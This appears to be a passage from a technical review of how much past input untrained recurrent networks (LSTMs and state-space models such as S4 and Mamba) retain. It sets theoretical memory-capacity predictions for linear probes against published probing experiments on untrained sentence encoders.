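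Charles and colleagues also studied inputs without zeros, where each of the d streams is a mixture of the same R underlying signals. The network then needs about R(T + d) units instead of dT, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the type of signal. For two underlying signals, 40 streams and 100 steps, this is 280 instead of 4,000. Recovering the inputs again requires solving an optimization problem for each state. If the mixture is the same in every sequence, a linear readout benefits too, because the inputs then vary in only R directions.

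Text encoded as one-hot vectors is sparse, but not sparse enough to allow sequences longer than the number of units, N. A sequence of T tokens from a vocabulary of size D gives DT numbers, of which T are nonzero. The number of nonzero entries K therefore equals T, and the theorem requires more units than tokens. Sparsity could allow a sequence longer than N only if most of its steps carried no token.

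### Typical and worst-case sequences

The same problem arises in trained language models when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews research on this problem and describes how a readout for one feature also picks up others that overlap with it. The results apply to stored tokens if each token-lag pair counts as one feature. A state that contains T tokens then has T active features out of T × D.

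Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to keep its error small for every combination of k active features out of m, and that no linear readout can do much better. The nonlinear search needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The difference comes from combinations in which all the interfering features push a score in the same direction. To keep the sum of k such pushes small, each must be smaller than about 1/k, which takes about k² dimensions for random vectors.

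In a typical combination the pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that about k log m dimensions are then enough for a readout that takes inner products, as in the token example. Perceptron theory gives the same scaling, with N/T having to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary. A probe's accuracy is an average over many sequences, so the typical case is the relevant one. Even a very accurate probe may fail on sequences whose code vectors happen to line up.

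### Correlated inputs

Correlations between inputs can raise the total memory capacity above N, up to the bound by Gonon and colleagues given earlier. They also derived a version that is never weaker and is easier to interpret. For a single input stream,

MC ≤ N × (peak of the input's power spectrum) / (average of the spectrum)

The power spectrum measures how much of the input's variance lies at each frequency. White noise has a flat spectrum, so the ratio is 1 and the bound is N. If the correlation between inputs j steps apart is r^j, with r between 0 and 1, the ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 19 at r = 0.9.

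Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, solved the case of a single linear unit exactly. A unit with a recurrent weight of zero contains only the current input. But if successive inputs have a correlation of about 0.905, a readout from this unit has an R² of 0.82 for the previous input, and the unit's total memory capacity is 5.5. The score for earlier inputs comes entirely from the correlation between inputs. As the recurrent weight approaches 1, the total rises to 20, which is exactly the bound for N = 1.

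Larger networks can fall short of the bound. Gonon and colleagues simulated a linear network of 15 units with a full-rank controllability matrix, which guarantees a capacity of 15 for independent inputs. With three kinds of correlated input, the capacity rose steadily as the correlations grew stronger but stayed below the bound. So full rank does not determine the total capacity when inputs are correlated.

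Correlations also let a readout predict future inputs. In Marzen's example, the unit without memory predicts the next input as well as it recovers the previous one. More memory does not necessarily improve prediction. For the same input, the predictive score falls to zero as the recurrent weight approaches 1 and the state becomes a long-run average.

### Guessing past words from their neighbours

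In natural text, a probe for an earlier word can combine a faint trace of that word with clearer traces of the words around it. For example, a trace of "York" makes it more likely that the word before it was "New". A linear probe can learn such regularities because it has separate weights for each candidate word, so training can set the weights for "New" to raise its score whenever the state contains the code for "York".

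The accuracy formula shows how large the effect can be. In the example with 500 units, the right token at lag 3 leads by 2.4 standard deviations, and the readout picks it out of 1,000 candidates 22 per cent of the time. If the neighbouring words narrow the choice to ten equally likely candidates, guessing among them would be right 10 per cent of the time. With the same 2.4 standard deviation lead, the readout picks the right one of the ten about 79 per cent of the time, even though the network retains no more of the token than before.

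A probe's accuracy on natural text therefore cannot be converted directly into a number of remembered tokens. Zhang and Bowman, for example, probed untrained LSTMs for neighbouring words using states produced by real sentences. With randomly drawn tokens, neighbours would no longer help the probe, and its accuracy at lag 3 in the earlier example would return to 22 per cent.

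## Predictions for untrained LSTMs and state-space models

If the theory holds for an LSTM with 500 units and small random weights, a linear probe should identify the current token and the two before it almost perfectly, but rarely tokens from five or more steps back. A probe for position should fail after the first few steps. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, should retain inputs for much longer before any training, because their designers choose the initial recurrent weights for that purpose. The numbers below are new calculations unless the text cites a source.

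### A linear approximation to the LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: a cell c_t and a hidden state h_t, which it computes from the cell. Three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what leaves it:

input gate: i_t = σ(W_i z_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f z_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

output gate: o_t = σ(W_o z_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

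candidate: c̃_t = tanh(W z_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

cell: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here z_t is the token's embedding, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is the logistic function, which maps 0 to ½.

Suppose that all biases are zero and the weights are small. Every gate is then close to ½, and tanh hardly changes its argument. The hidden state is about half the cell, so the candidate is about W z_t + ½U c_{t−1}, and half of it enters the cell. This gives

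c_t ≈ (½I + ¼U) c_{t−1} + ½W z_t

which is the linear network of the earlier theorems, with A = ½I + ¼U. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived the same matrix in a study of LSTM stability without input. Since h_t is about c_t/2, a linear probe can recover the same information from either vector.

The untrained encoders that Zhang and Bowman probed had 500 units per direction, zero biases, and weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. If their 500-dimensional embeddings came from the same range, the total input to a gate has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Gate values then stay mostly between 0.48 and 0.52, so the linear approximation should be accurate.

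The entries of U have a standard deviation of 0.058, so its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 0.058 × √500, or 1.29. The factor ¼ shrinks the disc to a radius of 0.32, and adding ½I moves its centre to 0.5. The eigenvalues of A therefore range in size from 0.18 to 0.82, which means that the fastest-decaying component of the cell keeps 18 per cent of its value at each step and the slowest keeps 82 per cent.

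### How biases and width change the decay

Many LSTMs start with a forget-gate bias of 1, which raises the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.73 and moves the whole disc to the right by 0.23. The rate also depends on the width of the network and on how the initialization scales weights with width:

| Weight range | Units | Forget-gate bias | Share kept by the slowest component at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
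| ±0.1 | 500 | 0 | 0.82 |
| ±0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.96 |
| ±0.1 | 500 | 1 | 1.05 |
| ±1/√N | any | 0 | 0.64 |
| ±1/√N | any | 1 | 0.88 |

A value above 1 means that small activity grows instead of fading. Fioratti and colleagues give a formula for the point at which this starts. When all units have the same gate values, the critical spectral radius of U is

(1 − f) / (i × o)

With zero biases, this threshold is 0.5/0.25 = 2, above the 500-unit network's 1.29. With a forget-gate bias of 1, it falls to 1.08, so the same random weights make the zero state unstable, with about 20 of the 500 eigenvalues outside the unit circle. Fioratti and colleagues simulated LSTMs without input, using either zero or random gate biases, and found that chaotic activity began at the point given by their general formula.

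Changing only the forget-gate bias may therefore have different effects on short and long sequences. In short sentences, the activity is still small, and early tokens should be easier to recover because some components of the cell retain them. In long sequences, the activity grows until the units saturate, and the network's own fluctuations may then act like noise. Strong inputs could suppress these fluctuations, but this network's inputs are weak.

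Chrono initialization (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018, *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*) gives LSTM units a wide range of time scales. It sets each forget-gate bias to the log of a uniform draw from [1, T_max − 1], where T_max is the longest dependency the designer expects, and the input-gate bias to the negative of that value. A unit with time scale τ then has a forget gate of 1 − 1/τ and an input gate of 1/τ. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) calls the inverse of the input gate the characteristic forgetting time. If the recurrent connections are ignored, this time is 2 steps for a zero-bias LSTM and about 50 for a typical unit with T_max = 100.

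Longer time scales do not make this network less stable. According to Fioratti and colleagues, if the output-gate biases are zero, the critical spectral radius remains 2 for any T_max because the smaller input gates exactly offset the larger forget gates. However, the smaller input gates also weaken each new token, so old tokens interfere more with recent ones. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that chrono initialization generally puts far too much emphasis on long-term dependencies unless T_max is carefully controlled. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews theoretical analyses of trained LSTMs in which the forget gate dominates the network's time scale.

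### Previous tokens

A forecast of token accuracy needs one more simplification. Let A be a normal matrix (one with perpendicular eigenvectors) whose eigenvalues spread evenly over the disc. Let the embeddings have as many entries as the cell and enter it through an orthogonal matrix. The R² values of all the embedding's entries at lag τ then add up to

S_τ = Σ_i |λ_i|^{2τ} (1 − |λ_i|²)

and the right token leads a random candidate by about √S_τ standard deviations. For 500 units and 1,000 equally frequent, independent tokens, perceptron theory gives these accuracies:

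| Lag | Summed R² (maximum 500) | Lead in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 18.7 | 100% |
| 1 | 92 | 9.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 99% |
| 3 | 14 | 3.7 | 66% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 8% |

The real matrix is not normal, but a real untrained LSTM should still have at least as much total memory beyond any given lag as the table implies, though not necessarily at each single lag. The total R² over all lags from k upwards equals the sum of squared entries of K^k, where K is the matrix A in coordinates that make the state uncorrelated. By Schur's inequality, that sum is at least Σ|λ_i|^{2k}, its value when the matrix is normal. A probe fitted on few examples of each word will do worse than these R² values suggest.

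Width should have a large effect on accuracy. With 1,000 units and the same weight range, the predicted accuracy at lag 4 rises from 25 to 91 per cent. Part of this gain comes from slower decay. If the experimenter also shrinks the weights to keep the decay rates the same, the predicted accuracy is 61 per cent. A comparison of network widths should therefore also report the decay rates.

In a stack of LSTM layers that all read from left to right, the second layer receives the hidden states of the first, so old tokens reach it by several routes. The token from three steps ago may be in the first layer's memory for all three steps, in the second layer's memory for all three, or divided between them. Adding up these routes for two layers of 500 units gives the following sizes, relative to the current token's contribution:

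| Lag | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

A probe of the second layer should recover the previous token slightly better than the current one. Jaeger's proof that recovery never improves with lag does not rule this out, because it assumes that the probe reads the network's full state, and the second layer is only half of that state. Probes of an untrained second layer should therefore be worse than probes of the first at identifying the current word and better at identifying words several steps back. A researcher who found this pattern in a trained model might take it as evidence that higher layers learn to collect context, even though it should also appear without training.

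### Position

An LSTM with zero biases and a zero initial state has no signal that tracks position independently of its input. If its tokens are random and their embeddings average to zero, the average state is zero at every position, and a linear probe for position can do no better than chance.

In practice there is usually some constant signal, such as a bias, a start token or an average embedding that isn't zero. Let m be a constant input to the linear network. After t steps, its total contribution is

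(I + A + A² + … + A^{t−1}) m = (I − A^t)(I − A)⁻¹ m

This approaches a fixed vector, and only the term with A^t still depends on position. After 20 steps, the slowest-decaying component of that term has shrunk to 0.82^20, or about 2 per cent, of its starting size, and the others shrink faster. The term changes by even less between steps 20 and 21, while each new token still moves the state as much as it did at the start.

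A start token fades like any other token. Its lead over a random candidate falls below one standard deviation at seven steps, according to the calculation behind the accuracy table. A probe should therefore identify the first few positions, make large errors over the next few, and predict nearly the same position for all later ones.

A neural-network probe can also use the growth in the state's variance as inputs accumulate. The variance reaches 56 per cent of its final value after one token, 76 per cent after two, 86 per cent after three and 91 per cent after four. The squared length of a 500-entry state fluctuates by at least 6 per cent from one random sequence to another, so the probe should be able to use this growth to distinguish only the first three or four positions.

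The unstable LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1 is an exception. Its slowest components grow by about 5 per cent per step, so they take tens of steps to saturate the units. The length of the state vector keeps growing during that time, and a neural-network probe might read position from it well beyond step 20.

A recurrent network's ability to count can still be limited after training. Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reproduce one number from a random sequence. A one-layer tanh network with n units could learn to reproduce the nth number from the end. When all sequences had ten numbers, the networks could instead count from the start, but only within a similar limit.

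### Functions of the history

The ½I part of the LSTM's matrix halves a token's code at every step without changing its direction, so repeated occurrences of the same token add up. If a token occurred one and three steps ago, the cell contains its code with a strength of ½ + ⅛, along with remnants that U has mixed into other directions. A linear readout can therefore recover a count of the token's occurrences, weighted toward recent ones.

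The readout's accuracy depends on the vocabulary size. With 20 symbols, R² should be close to 1. With 1,000 equally frequent tokens, the readout must recover about 1,000 nearly uncorrelated counts from only 500 dimensions, so the average R² cannot exceed about one half. In both cases, an ordinary count over a long text should decode poorly because early occurrences have faded.

If two words each occurred once and both are recent, the difference between their fading counts shows which occurred later. With a large vocabulary, a probe should not be able to recover the order of two words 15 and 20 steps back.

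Products of inputs enter the state through the gates. An input that changes the forget gate by 0.02 changes how much of the old cell state is kept, which creates a term containing both the new input and an old one. In a tanh network without biases, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the state. Gating breaks this symmetry, as Fioratti and colleagues also note, so the state can contain products of two inputs. But with the weights Zhang and Bowman used, the product terms are only about 4 per cent as large as the linear ones and are divided among a huge number of possible products, so the R² for any particular product should be close to zero.

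A linear classifier can still detect a particular pair of words by adding the score for "New" at lag 1 to the score for "York" at lag 0 and setting a threshold that only the pair exceeds. It cannot detect a target such as "exactly one of the last two inputs was positive" this way.

Some of these predictions follow from published theorems and others from the new calculations above. They assume a one-layer, zero-bias LSTM with 500 units, weights within ±0.1 and random tokens:

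| Probe target | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token at a given lag | Accuracy falls smoothly as the lag grows | Accuracy recovers at a longer lag | Jaeger's theorem, with a new extension to tokens |
| Token at lag 3 to 5 | Wider networks, slower decay within the stable range and more probe data all help | No gain from any of them | Frady and colleagues' formula, with new values for the LSTM |
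| Position | Late positions look alike | Accurate answers at step 30 | Jaeger's echo state property, with a new estimate of the rate |
| Fading count, 20 symbols | R² close to 1 | R² below one half with ample data | New calculation |
| Product of two inputs, linear probe | R² close to 0 | A clearly positive R² on new data | New calculation |

Experiments on natural sentences test these predictions less directly, because neighbouring words help predict each other and certain words often begin or end a sentence.

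### State-space models

State-space models remove the squashing function from the recurrence. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) explains that they process each entry of the input vector, called a channel, separately. For one channel with input u_t, the state has N entries, and each follows its own rule:

s_{n,t} = λ_n s_{n,t−1} + b_n u_t, with λ_n = exp(Δ a_n)

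The negative real part of a_n makes the entry fade, and an imaginary part, if present, makes it rotate as it fades. The step size Δ sets how fast the entry fades and rotates.

A linear network takes this form when its eigenvectors are the coordinates, so the linear theorems apply directly to the first layer of S4, an early model of this kind. With white-noise input, one channel has a total memory capacity of at most its number of real state entries, and the memory curve depends only on the λ_n. Later layers receive nonlinear functions of the tokens, so the theorems apply less directly to them.

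The separate channels give these models a large state. An LSTM with 500 units and 500-entry embeddings can hold one embedding's worth of recoverable variance, while a state-space layer with 500 channels and N real entries per channel can hold up to N embeddings' worth. *Mambalaya* (2026) gives N = 16 for the first version of Mamba, a widely used state-space language model.

A probe can recover this memory only if it reads the internal state. The layer's output combines the N entries of each channel into a single number, so a linear probe of the output can again recover at most one embedding's worth of input. Probing the state and probing the output should therefore give very different results for the same untrained model.

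### How the models choose their initial eigenvalues

S4 takes its initial values from HiPPO (high-order polynomial projection operators) theory. In its most common version, the N state entries are the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the entire input so far, with all past times weighted equally. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that the fit is good for smooth inputs. A random sequence of tokens jumps at every step, so this result gives little information about how well it can be recovered from the state.

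S4D simplifies S4 by keeping only the eigenvalues, which its S4D-Lin scheme sets to a_n = −½ + iπn. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced the Linear Recurrent Unit, which instead draws random eigenvalues from a ring just inside the unit circle. They concluded that long-range performance depends on the distribution of the eigenvalues at initialization, not on S4's particular formula. Ordinary random matrices are riskier. *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) shows that a standard initialization for feedforward networks becomes unstable in linear recurrent networks over long sequences.

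*Mamba* (2023) sets a_n = −(n + 1) by default, without an imaginary part, and initially draws the step sizes from between 0.001 and 0.1. Applying that range to S4D-Lin as well gives the following comparison:

| Model at initialization | Share an entry keeps at each step |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 500 units, weights ±0.1, zero biases | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| S4D-Lin | 0.951 to 0.9995 |
| Linear Recurrent Unit, with a ring from 0.9 to 0.999 | 0.9 to 0.999 |
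| Mamba, slowest entry of a channel | 0.905 to 0.999 |
| Mamba, fastest of 16 entries | 0.20 to 0.98 |

In an S4D-Lin channel with Δ = 0.01, every entry shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step, and the entries rotate at multiples of a frequency whose period is 200 steps. The channel therefore behaves much like the ring described earlier, with 200 places but fewer independent units. With 32 complex entries, which provide 63 independent real numbers, the predicted R² for white noise is about 0.27 over most of the first 200 lags and 0.04 over most of the next 200. The design trades accuracy at short lags for a much longer memory, and the predicted R² is only 0.47 even for the current input.

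The slow decay should also make position easier to decode than in an LSTM. With a constant input, an entry that keeps 0.9995 of its value per step continues to rise for thousands of steps. An entry that keeps all of its value (λ = 1) counts steps exactly, and Orvieto and colleagues use such an entry in their proof to tell the network which step it is on. A probe should therefore be able to estimate position over hundreds of steps in an untrained state-space model whose inputs have a nonzero average.

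The linear theorems fit Mamba less well because it computes its step size and input weights from the current token. It multiplies the token's vector by these weights, so the state does not contain a simple copy of the embedding. But each token still leaves a characteristic trace, which a probe for token identity can learn. Because the weights depend on the token, some tokens also erase more of the past than others.

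Mamba's real eigenvalues create another difficulty because each of the 16 state entries is a running average over a different time scale, and these averages overlap heavily. Orvieto and colleagues point out that, with real eigenvalues, input reconstruction becomes exponentially more ill-conditioned as the number of state entries grows. A probe of an untrained Mamba layer should therefore detect that a token occurred recently more reliably than it can tell whether the token occurred 11 or 12 steps ago. The last few tokens are an exception because the layer can also access them through a short convolution that mixes neighbouring inputs before the recurrence. Recent tokens also have more influence in trained models; *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance.

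### Measurements at initialization

Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, measured memory curves for S4D layers with N = 32 before training. They fed in uniform random numbers, recorded 1,024 steps and compared five sets of eigenvalues. To remove chance correlations, they repeated the measurement with shuffled inputs and discarded values that did not clearly exceed the shuffled results. The two sets based on HiPPO gave longer and stronger memory than random, evenly spaced real or evenly spaced complex eigenvalues. In theory, all five should reach the same total memory, but rounding error left the HiPPO-based sets with far more usable directions than the others.

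Even after training on an image task, the other three sets had less memory than the HiPPO-based sets had before training. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues froze the eigenvalues and trained the rest of the model. On PathX, an image task with very long sequences, one HiPPO-based set reached a best accuracy of 93.2 per cent with frozen eigenvalues and 92.2 per cent with trained ones. With random eigenvalues, freezing reduced the best accuracy from 87.7 to 82.0 per cent. Good performance on a long task therefore does not show that a model learned its recurrent memory.

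Orvieto and colleagues reconstructed images of handwritten digits from the final state of a random diagonal network that had read them one pixel at a time. They could recover only the last part of the image when the eigenvalues filled the whole unit disc, but could recover all of it when every eigenvalue had a magnitude of at least 0.99. They used the exact eigenvalues for the reconstruction instead of fitting a probe, so the result shows what the state contained but not how many examples a probe would need to find it.

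Gallicchio and Ceni (2024), in *Reservoir Memory Networks*, added memory to an echo state network by placing an untrained ring of linear units in front of the usual untrained tanh units. This raised classification accuracy on the same kind of digit task from at most 77 per cent to 94 per cent.

*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) tested several untrained recurrent units. Each unit received 5 to 8 symbols, followed by a delay of up to 500 steps. A ridge probe then predicted the answers to questions such as which symbol followed a given one or how often a symbol had occurred. The initial decay rates were between 0.97 and 0.9995, so the slowest-decaying entries still had 78 per cent of their value after 500 steps. In the 500-unit LSTM, less than a hundred-millionth of the value would remain after 100 steps.

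Elsayed and colleagues' own unit, SRM, retained the answers to most questions before training, but its designers had built in much of what the probe found. SRM stores each symbol together with the previous one, which allowed the probe to identify neighbours. It also has a clock made of fixed oscillations, which the probe needed to find the symbol at a given position. The researchers matched the units by amount of computation rather than state size, so SRM's advantage over some of the others may also come from its larger state.

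No untrained unit allowed the probe to compute sums modulo 3 or to track an object through swaps among three cups. A separate test with five cups used recurrent transformations chosen by hand so that each swap moved the stored position correctly. A linear probe then located the object perfectly after any number of swaps. With SRM's random transformations, the probe's accuracy was close to chance after six swaps.

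## Probing experiments on untrained recurrent encoders

The closest published test of these predictions is Zhang and Bowman's 2018 experiment, which tested how well probes could identify neighbouring words. The calculations above assume the same size and initialization as the first layer of their untrained encoder. Other studies from that period probed untrained encoders for sentence length, word content and word order, and one of their results still lacks a good explanation.

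### Neighbouring words

Zhang and Bowman compared encoders trained on four tasks: translation, language modelling, reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding) and predicting the sentences before and after it (skip-thought). The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences. The untrained encoder had two layers, each processing the sentence in both directions, and used the small random weights described earlier.

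The probe took the hidden state of one layer at one word of a *Wall Street Journal* sentence and predicted the word a fixed number of positions earlier or later. The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the data. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, rather than a linear classifier.

Every trained encoder scored below the untrained ones. The first layer did better than the second on a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to do better on more distant words, especially in untrained encoders. In untrained stacks of up to four layers, accuracy peaked sharply around the current word in the lower layers and fell off more gently in the upper ones.

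The decline with distance and the flatter curves in upper layers both fit the linear approximation of the LSTM. The earlier calculation assumed that every layer reads left to right. In a bidirectional stack, the second layer receives both the forward and backward outputs of the first, so the exact sizes do not carry over, but the delay for a distant word can still be split across the layers. Zhang and Bowman give a similar explanation, comparing depth in LSTMs to depth in convolutional networks, where higher layers cover more of the input. They also connect it to earlier findings that the upper layers of trained LSTMs encode more abstract syntax. Their results for untrained encoders show that at least the wider coverage of the sentence does not have to be learned.

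The experiment does not test the predicted rate of decay. The predictions were for random tokens, a linear probe and plenty of data. In newspaper text, a word can be partly predicted from its neighbours, which raises the probe's accuracy, but the probe has at most 1,000 examples of each target word, which lowers its accuracy. A match in absolute accuracy would therefore be weak evidence for the predictions.

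With weights this small, the untrained LSTM is nearly linear, so its total linear memory is already close to the maximum for its size. Training that pushes the gates away from ½ has little room to increase that total and can easily reduce it. This makes the worse recovery after training less surprising, but the theorems do not imply it, because training could still have improved recovery at the few distances the probe tested, and because the limit applies to linear readouts, not to neural-network probes.

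The autoencoders also show that an encoder can retain the words of a sentence and still get a low probe score. The decoder had no attention, so it could not consult every encoder state and had to rebuild the sentence from the final one. It did so almost perfectly, with a perplexity between 1.0 and 1.2, where 1 means complete certainty about each correct word. Yet probes identified neighbouring words less accurately from these encoders than from random ones. The trained encoders probably stored the words in a form that their own decoder could use easily but the probe could not.

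### Grammatical tags

Zhang and Bowman ran the neighbour test to explain a puzzling result on tagging. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 supertags, which describe in detail how a word combines with the words around it. The baseline ignored context and gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one of two random initializations, which gave similar results:

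| Task and share of probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained embeddings | Untrained first layer | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

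When probes were trained on all the data, an untrained layer scored 3.5 points above its own embeddings on parts of speech and 13.8 points above them on supertags. The best language models gained 6.4 and 21.1 points over theirs. The untrained layer therefore achieved more than half of the trained models' gain from context on parts of speech and about two thirds on supertags.

With 1 per cent of the data (a few hundred sentences), the untrained encoder fell below the baseline on both tasks. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe trained on many examples reads the neighbouring words from the state and memorizes which tag goes with which configuration of words, for example that "run" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". With few examples, most configurations in the test sentences are new. The neighbour test supports part of this account by showing that untrained states contain the necessary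 words. It also shows that the trained encoders' higher tagging scores cannot come from a better record of neighbouring words, because their record is worse.

The evidence that the probe memorizes configurations is indirect, though. A stronger test would check whether its errors fall mainly on word combinations missing from its training data. Poor embeddings also explain some of the drop. A random embedding carries no information about the grammar of a word the probe has never seen, whereas a probe using only the best language model's embeddings reached 89.7 per cent on parts of speech with 1 per cent of the data.

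The traces of neighbouring words can even lower accuracy when data are scarce. With 1 per cent of the data, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 79.1 per cent for the untrained embeddings to 74.5 for the first layer and 68.7 for the second. This is consistent with the earlier results on sample size, since each additional trace gives the probe more chance correlations to fit.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) later found a similar result with ELMo, a large LSTM language model. On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer did no better than an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings.

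### Length, word content and order

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, probed one vector per sentence rather than one state per word. The sentences had 5 to 28 words, and each of the ten tasks had 100,000 training examples. The encoder was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 512 hidden units. Its recurrent part was untrained, but it received pre-trained 300-dimensional word embeddings.

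The sentence vector was either the last hidden state or the result of max pooling, which takes the largest value each unit reaches anywhere in the sentence. The theory of memory applies directly only to the last state, because with max pooling a word can affect the vector even if it leaves no trace in the last state.

Wieting and Kiela used the same tasks in *No Training Required*, with vectors of 4,096 entries and logistic regression as the probe. Besides a random LSTM, they tested a bidirectional echo state network and a random projection that ignores word order. All three pooled over the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks:

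| Task | Majority guess | Conneau and colleagues: LSTM, last state | Conneau and colleagues: LSTM, max pooling | Wieting and Kiela: projection | Wieting and Kiela: LSTM | Wieting and Kiela: echo state network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, six ranges | 20.0 | 36.7 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 43.8 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 70.6 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 |
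| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| Intruder word | 50.0 | 51.1 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Sentence length is the closest these experiments come to a test of position. The theory predicts that a single late state holds almost no record of how many steps have passed, and the last-state score is low, at 36.7 per cent. The same architecture reached 99.3 per cent after training as an autoencoder. Some of the untrained score may come from differences in how short and long sentences typically end. The high scores with max pooling do not contradict the prediction, because pooling takes the largest values across all of a sentence's states, and the largest of many values tends to be larger than the largest of a few. Length can also be recovered without recurrence, since an average of the word embeddings scored 66.6 per cent.

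For word content, the last-state score of 43.8 per cent is consistent with a memory of a few words. A probe that always detected the last five words of a 12-word sentence and never detected earlier ones would score about 42 per cent. But the published score averages over all positions, so a sharp cut-off in memory and a slow decline could produce the same score.

A probe on the last state did no better than chance at detecting two swapped neighbouring words, which could occur anywhere in the sentence. This fits fading memory, but the probe also has to learn which word order is normal, and that alone might explain the failure. Swapped clauses were easier to detect, possibly because the words in the final clause already suggest that it belongs at the beginning.

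In Wieting and Kiela's results, the order-free projection was best at identifying which word occurred, while the recurrent encoders were better at everything that depends on order or length. The theory gives reason to expect this trade-off, because a recurrent state uses part of its limited capacity to store earlier words, which interfere with the current one.

### Sentence classification with random encoders

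Wieting and Kiela focused mainly on practical tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection. The best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above the trained skip-thought model across ten of these tasks. These results depend little on memory of word order. On one sentiment task, for example, the order-free projection scored 81.8 per cent and the echo state network 83.0. Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the performance comes from the pre-trained word embeddings.

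Their comparison of initializations is more relevant to the theory. They drew the weights of the random LSTM from several distributions and averaged its scores over the ten tasks. If the vector's 4,096 entries are split evenly between the two reading directions, each direction has 2,048 units, which allows a new estimate of the spectral radius of its recurrent weights:

| Distribution of weights | Estimated spectral radius | Average score, random LSTM | Average score, projection |
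|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±1/√N | 0.58 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Uniform, ±0.1 | 2.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 45 | 69.4 | 81.5 |

An LSTM with zero biases becomes unstable above a spectral radius of 2, according to the formula by Fioratti and colleagues. The LSTM's score dropped slightly just above that value and fell sharply far above it, while the score of the projection, which has no recurrence, hardly changed. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, the LSTM's score fell from 72.4 to 33.9.

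Theories of saturation and chaos would both predict this result, so it does not distinguish between them. Very large weights saturate the gates and units even without chaotic activity. Wieting and Kiela did not measure the dynamics and considered it unclear whether random LSTMs have the echo state property.

### The intruder word

In one task, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences, and the probe had to decide whether a sentence had been changed. Each replacement formed pairs with the words on either side that were about as common as the original pairs, and no replacement appeared in both the training and the test data. With max pooling, the untrained LSTM scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 54.2 for averaged word embeddings and 81.2 for human judges.

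Conneau and colleagues pointed out that a random recurrent matrix provides a kind of positional code, but this should not help because the intruder can be anywhere in the sentence. They suspected that the architecture had some other useful bias. In a preliminary comparison with human judgements, the probe labelled 83 per cent of the sentences as modified, and they saw no clear reason for its errors.

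Memory capacity does not explain the score either. An untrained state can contain the replacement word and its neighbours, but the probe would still have to learn which words make sense together, which it could not do by memorizing particular replacements.

Wieting and Kiela did not reproduce the result. Their random LSTM and echo state network both scored 49.7 per cent, which is chance level, and even their two trained encoders reached only 53.0 and 54.5 per cent. The choice of probe does not explain the difference, because Conneau and colleagues also got 73.0 per cent for the untrained LSTM when they used logistic regression.

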